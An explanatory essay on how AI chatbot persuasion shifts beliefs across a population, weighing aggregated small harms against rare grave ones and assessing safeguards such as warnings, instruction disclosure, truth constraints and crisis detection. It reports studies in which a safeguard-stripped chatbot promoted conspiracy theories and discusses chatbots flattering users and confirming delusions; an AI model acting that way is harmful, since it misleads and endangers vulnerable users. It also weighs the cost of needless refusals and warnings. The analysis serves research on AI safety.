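*The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (Rose and Day, 1990) compared samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. Where average alcohol consumption was higher, a larger share of people drank heavily, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between average blood pressure and the share of people with high blood pressure was 0.85. Rose and Day concluded that a population's distribution shifts up or down as a whole.

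If that also happened with a psychological tendency, such as suspicion of other people, a small shift in the average could matter at the extremes. Suppose the tendency follows a bell curve, and anyone more than 3 SD above the original average comes to harm. The table uses the two shifts Velez and colleagues measured, after eight weeks of covert argument and after a single open conversation.

| Change in the population | People beyond the threshold, per million |
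|---|---|
| No change | 1,350 |
| Everyone moves 0.034 SD | 1,510 |
| Everyone moves 0.36 SD | 4,150 |
| The average stays the same, but the spread grows by 10% | 3,200 |

The smaller shift puts 12% more people beyond the threshold, or 16,000 more among 100 million users. The wider spread adds more than ten times as many, although the average stays the same. Researchers should therefore report the spread of answers as well as the average. If answers follow a bell curve, an experiment with 1,200 people in each group would usually detect a 10% difference in spread.

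We can't conclude that covert persuasion would harm 16,000 people, because the scale measured attitudes, not harm. The basic-income scale ran from 1 to 5 with an SD of about 1.4 points, so nobody could score 3 SD above the average. Strong support for a basic income also doesn't endanger anyone's health. Even on a scale that did measure danger, the people closest to the threshold might not shift the way everyone else does.

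Two kinds of conversation with similar average effects can produce different numbers of large changes in belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. The chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. From the averages alone, we would have expected slightly more large changes when it argued for the theory.

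### Can many small harms outweigh a few grave ones?

Suppose the chatbot in our example also causes each of its 100 million users two hours of needless worry a year. If we count an hour of worry as a tenth of an hour of healthy life lost, the total is about 2,300 years. That is more than the 1,798 years lost to psychotic episodes, so by the formula the worry is the bigger problem, a conclusion many people would reject.

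In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) defends adding up harms in this way. He argues that enough mutilations would be worse than one death, enough broken ankles worse than one mutilation, enough sprains worse than those broken ankles, and enough headaches worse than those sprains. If "worse than" carries through the chain, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Norcross adds that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, but few people think the government must impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience.

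In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) reaches the same conclusion by comparing risks. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million chance of dying, since about five of them would die. But most of us would accept that risk to avoid a day-long headache, so five million such headaches must be worse than one death.

Others think we should add up harms only when they are similarly serious. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes that saving many people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh preventing one death, but sparing people a very minor harm cannot, however many they are. By this principle, the company should ignore the worry when it conflicts with preventing psychosis.

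The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to ignoring small harms because doing so repeatedly can leave everyone worse off (*Parfit on aggregation and iteration*, 2012). Suppose a million people each face a year of pain. For each person in turn, we can either prevent that year or spare all million people one minute of pain. If we always prevent the year, everybody avoids a year of pain but suffers a million extra minutes, which is nearly two years.

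This objection matters to companies because they make many small decisions about the same users. A one-minute warning shown once to 100 million people takes up 190 years of their combined time. One such warning may be well worth it, but a company that added hundreds, each to prevent a single tragedy, could make its service worse for everyone.

### Does a small chance of grave harm count as a small harm?

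In our example, a vulnerable user has a 1 in 1,250 chance of an additional episode of psychosis, and any other user has a 1 in 500,000 chance. If we treat such a tiny chance as a trivial harm, nobody has a serious complaint, even though we know about 1,000 people will become ill.

An example in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) makes this hard to accept. A lottery will choose 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or one Californian whose name we know. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, but saving the Californian would surely be wrong. Norcross similarly argues that an imaginary law that executes two people whom officials will draw at random tomorrow is no better than one that names them today.

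But forbidding everything that will predictably kill someone would also be wrong. Francis discusses giving 100 million children a vaccine that prevents a serious but non-fatal disease and has a one-in-a-million risk of death. About 100 children would die, yet vaccinating seems right if the disease is bad enough, because each child can expect to benefit.

A company could defend its chatbot in the same way. The defence works only if each user can expect to gain more than they risk, and vulnerable users in our example face 400 times the risk that other users do. If a vaccine were 400 times as dangerous for 1% of children, doctors would try to identify those children before vaccinating them.

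### How much precaution does an unmeasured risk deserve?

An expected number of cases can hide how uncertain we are. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chatbot causes no psychosis and a 10% chance that it adds 1 in 10,000 to the average user's risk. With 100 million users, the expected number of additional episodes is again 1,000, but the true number would be either zero or 10,000. Someone who cares only about the expected number would spend as much to prevent this as to prevent 1,000 certain episodes, while a more cautious person would spend more to avoid the possibility of 10,000.

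Francis argues that we should sometimes protect many people from an unlikely disaster instead of saving a few people from certain death. In the paper's example, we can either save 100 Texans who are sure to die or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers all die. Protecting New York saves 800 people in expectation, so Francis would choose it.

We know the probability in that example, but the 10% for the chatbot would be largely a guess. If the right figure were 0.1%, the expected number of episodes would fall from 1,000 to 10. A call for precaution is therefore more convincing when there is some evidence for the risk, such as chat logs in which a chatbot repeatedly confirms delusions.

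How much evidence we need also depends on what the precaution involves. Rose thought that doctors could generally presume it safe to remove an unnatural exposure, such as smoking, but needed good evidence before giving healthy people something new. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. By similar reasoning, a company would need only fairly weak evidence of harm to stop rewarding its chatbot for flattery. It should have better evidence before making the chatbot end conversations with distressed people, who might have nobody else to talk to.

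### What an overreaction would cost

The estimate is incomplete without the benefits of persuasion. In one experiment in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues' chatbot lowered people's confidence in their conspiracy theory by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated subject. Of those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23.1% ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. Across the nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, the average reduction was 0.45 SD.

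Any measure that makes people harder to persuade in general puts these benefits at risk. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a 15-minute exercise about how language models work made people more resistant to both ethical and unethical persuasion.

Refusing to discuss dangerous subjects can also harm people. Suppose the company in our example prevented all 800 episodes among vulnerable users by having its chatbot refuse to talk about paranoid fears. If those conversations would have led one in 50 of the 200,000 exposed users to seek treatment, 4,000 people would lose that encouragement. The refusal could then do more harm than good, depending on how much the treatment would have helped.

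### Safeguards that act on everyone

Warnings like the one Orchinik and Rand tested can reach every user cheaply. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued with people about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 subjects, including the minimum wage and the death penalty.

The warning reduced persuasion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). That was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations on housing moved people relatively little to begin with. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference. The effect was similar across topics, but all of them were political, and Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future research.

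The content of a notice makes a large difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What participants saw | Movement towards the chatbot's side, points |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 |

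The label probably failed because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise found, in an experiment with 1,601 Americans, that labelling written messages had no significant effect. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI but not what the AI is trying to achieve. A rule requiring companies to disclose the AI's aim would need enforcement, because a dishonest campaign could lie about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures that outsiders can audit.

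Warnings may weaken persuasion less when it relies on good evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points among these participants, compared with 10.9 points among those who were not told. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about half the effect.

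Like any average, the average reduction from a warning can hide what happens to a small group. Suppose that, without a warning, 9,800 people move 8 points and 200 vulnerable people move 50. The average is 8.84 points. If the warning halves the effect on the 9,800 and does nothing for the 200, the average falls to 4.92 points. That 44% reduction is close to the one Orchinik and Rand found, but the people in most danger would be no safer. Someone in a manic episode may ignore a warning or decide that it is part of a plot.

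Companies can also change what the chatbot says. Costello and colleagues ran two further experiments on conspiracy theories with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, and in the second they instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, its effect was 11.9 points without the instruction and 4.6 with it. When it argued against one, the effects were 12.9 and 11.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This safeguard is more selective than a general warning because it mainly weakens persuasion that depends on falsehoods. But a campaigner who controls the chatbot's instructions can leave it out.

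Independent audits are better suited to finding hidden instructions than rare harms to individual users. If a company gives every user's chatbot the same hidden instruction, an auditor who finds it once can expose it for everyone. The same audit would probably miss a delusion that builds up over weeks in one person's private conversations.

### Safeguards for the few

Crisis detection targets those private conversations. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the 200,000 exposed vulnerable users in our example, and the response halves their added risk. This would prevent 320 episodes. If the detector also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 99.8 million users, about 1 million people would get a response they did not need, and six out of seven flags would be wrong. The company could reasonably show everyone flagged the number of a crisis line, but it could not reasonably lock their accounts or call the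 police.

Stronger protections include shortening sessions and stopping the chatbot from using its memory of a user's suspicions. To apply these only to vulnerable users, a company has to know who they are. People may not disclose a diagnosis, and many adults would resent a company guessing at one. Even the Dutch researchers with 100 days of teenagers' diaries could not reliably predict who would respond badly to social media. Responding to what someone writes may be more practical, for example when they say they have stopped sleeping or that their neighbours are following them.

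Officials who rely on AI advice are a different kind of high-risk group, because the danger comes from their power. Colleagues who check important claims without using the same assistant might help them, but a crisis line would not.

Making a chatbot less willing to agree with everything could protect vulnerable people without identifying them. If this reduced the added chance of an episode by 40% for all users in our example, it would prevent about 400 episodes, compared with 320 for the detector. The people helped would include some of the 198 outside the vulnerable group, whom the detector was not designed to find. But the company might lose some users who prefer flattery, which gives it a commercial reason to choose the detector even when the change to the chatbot would prevent more harm.
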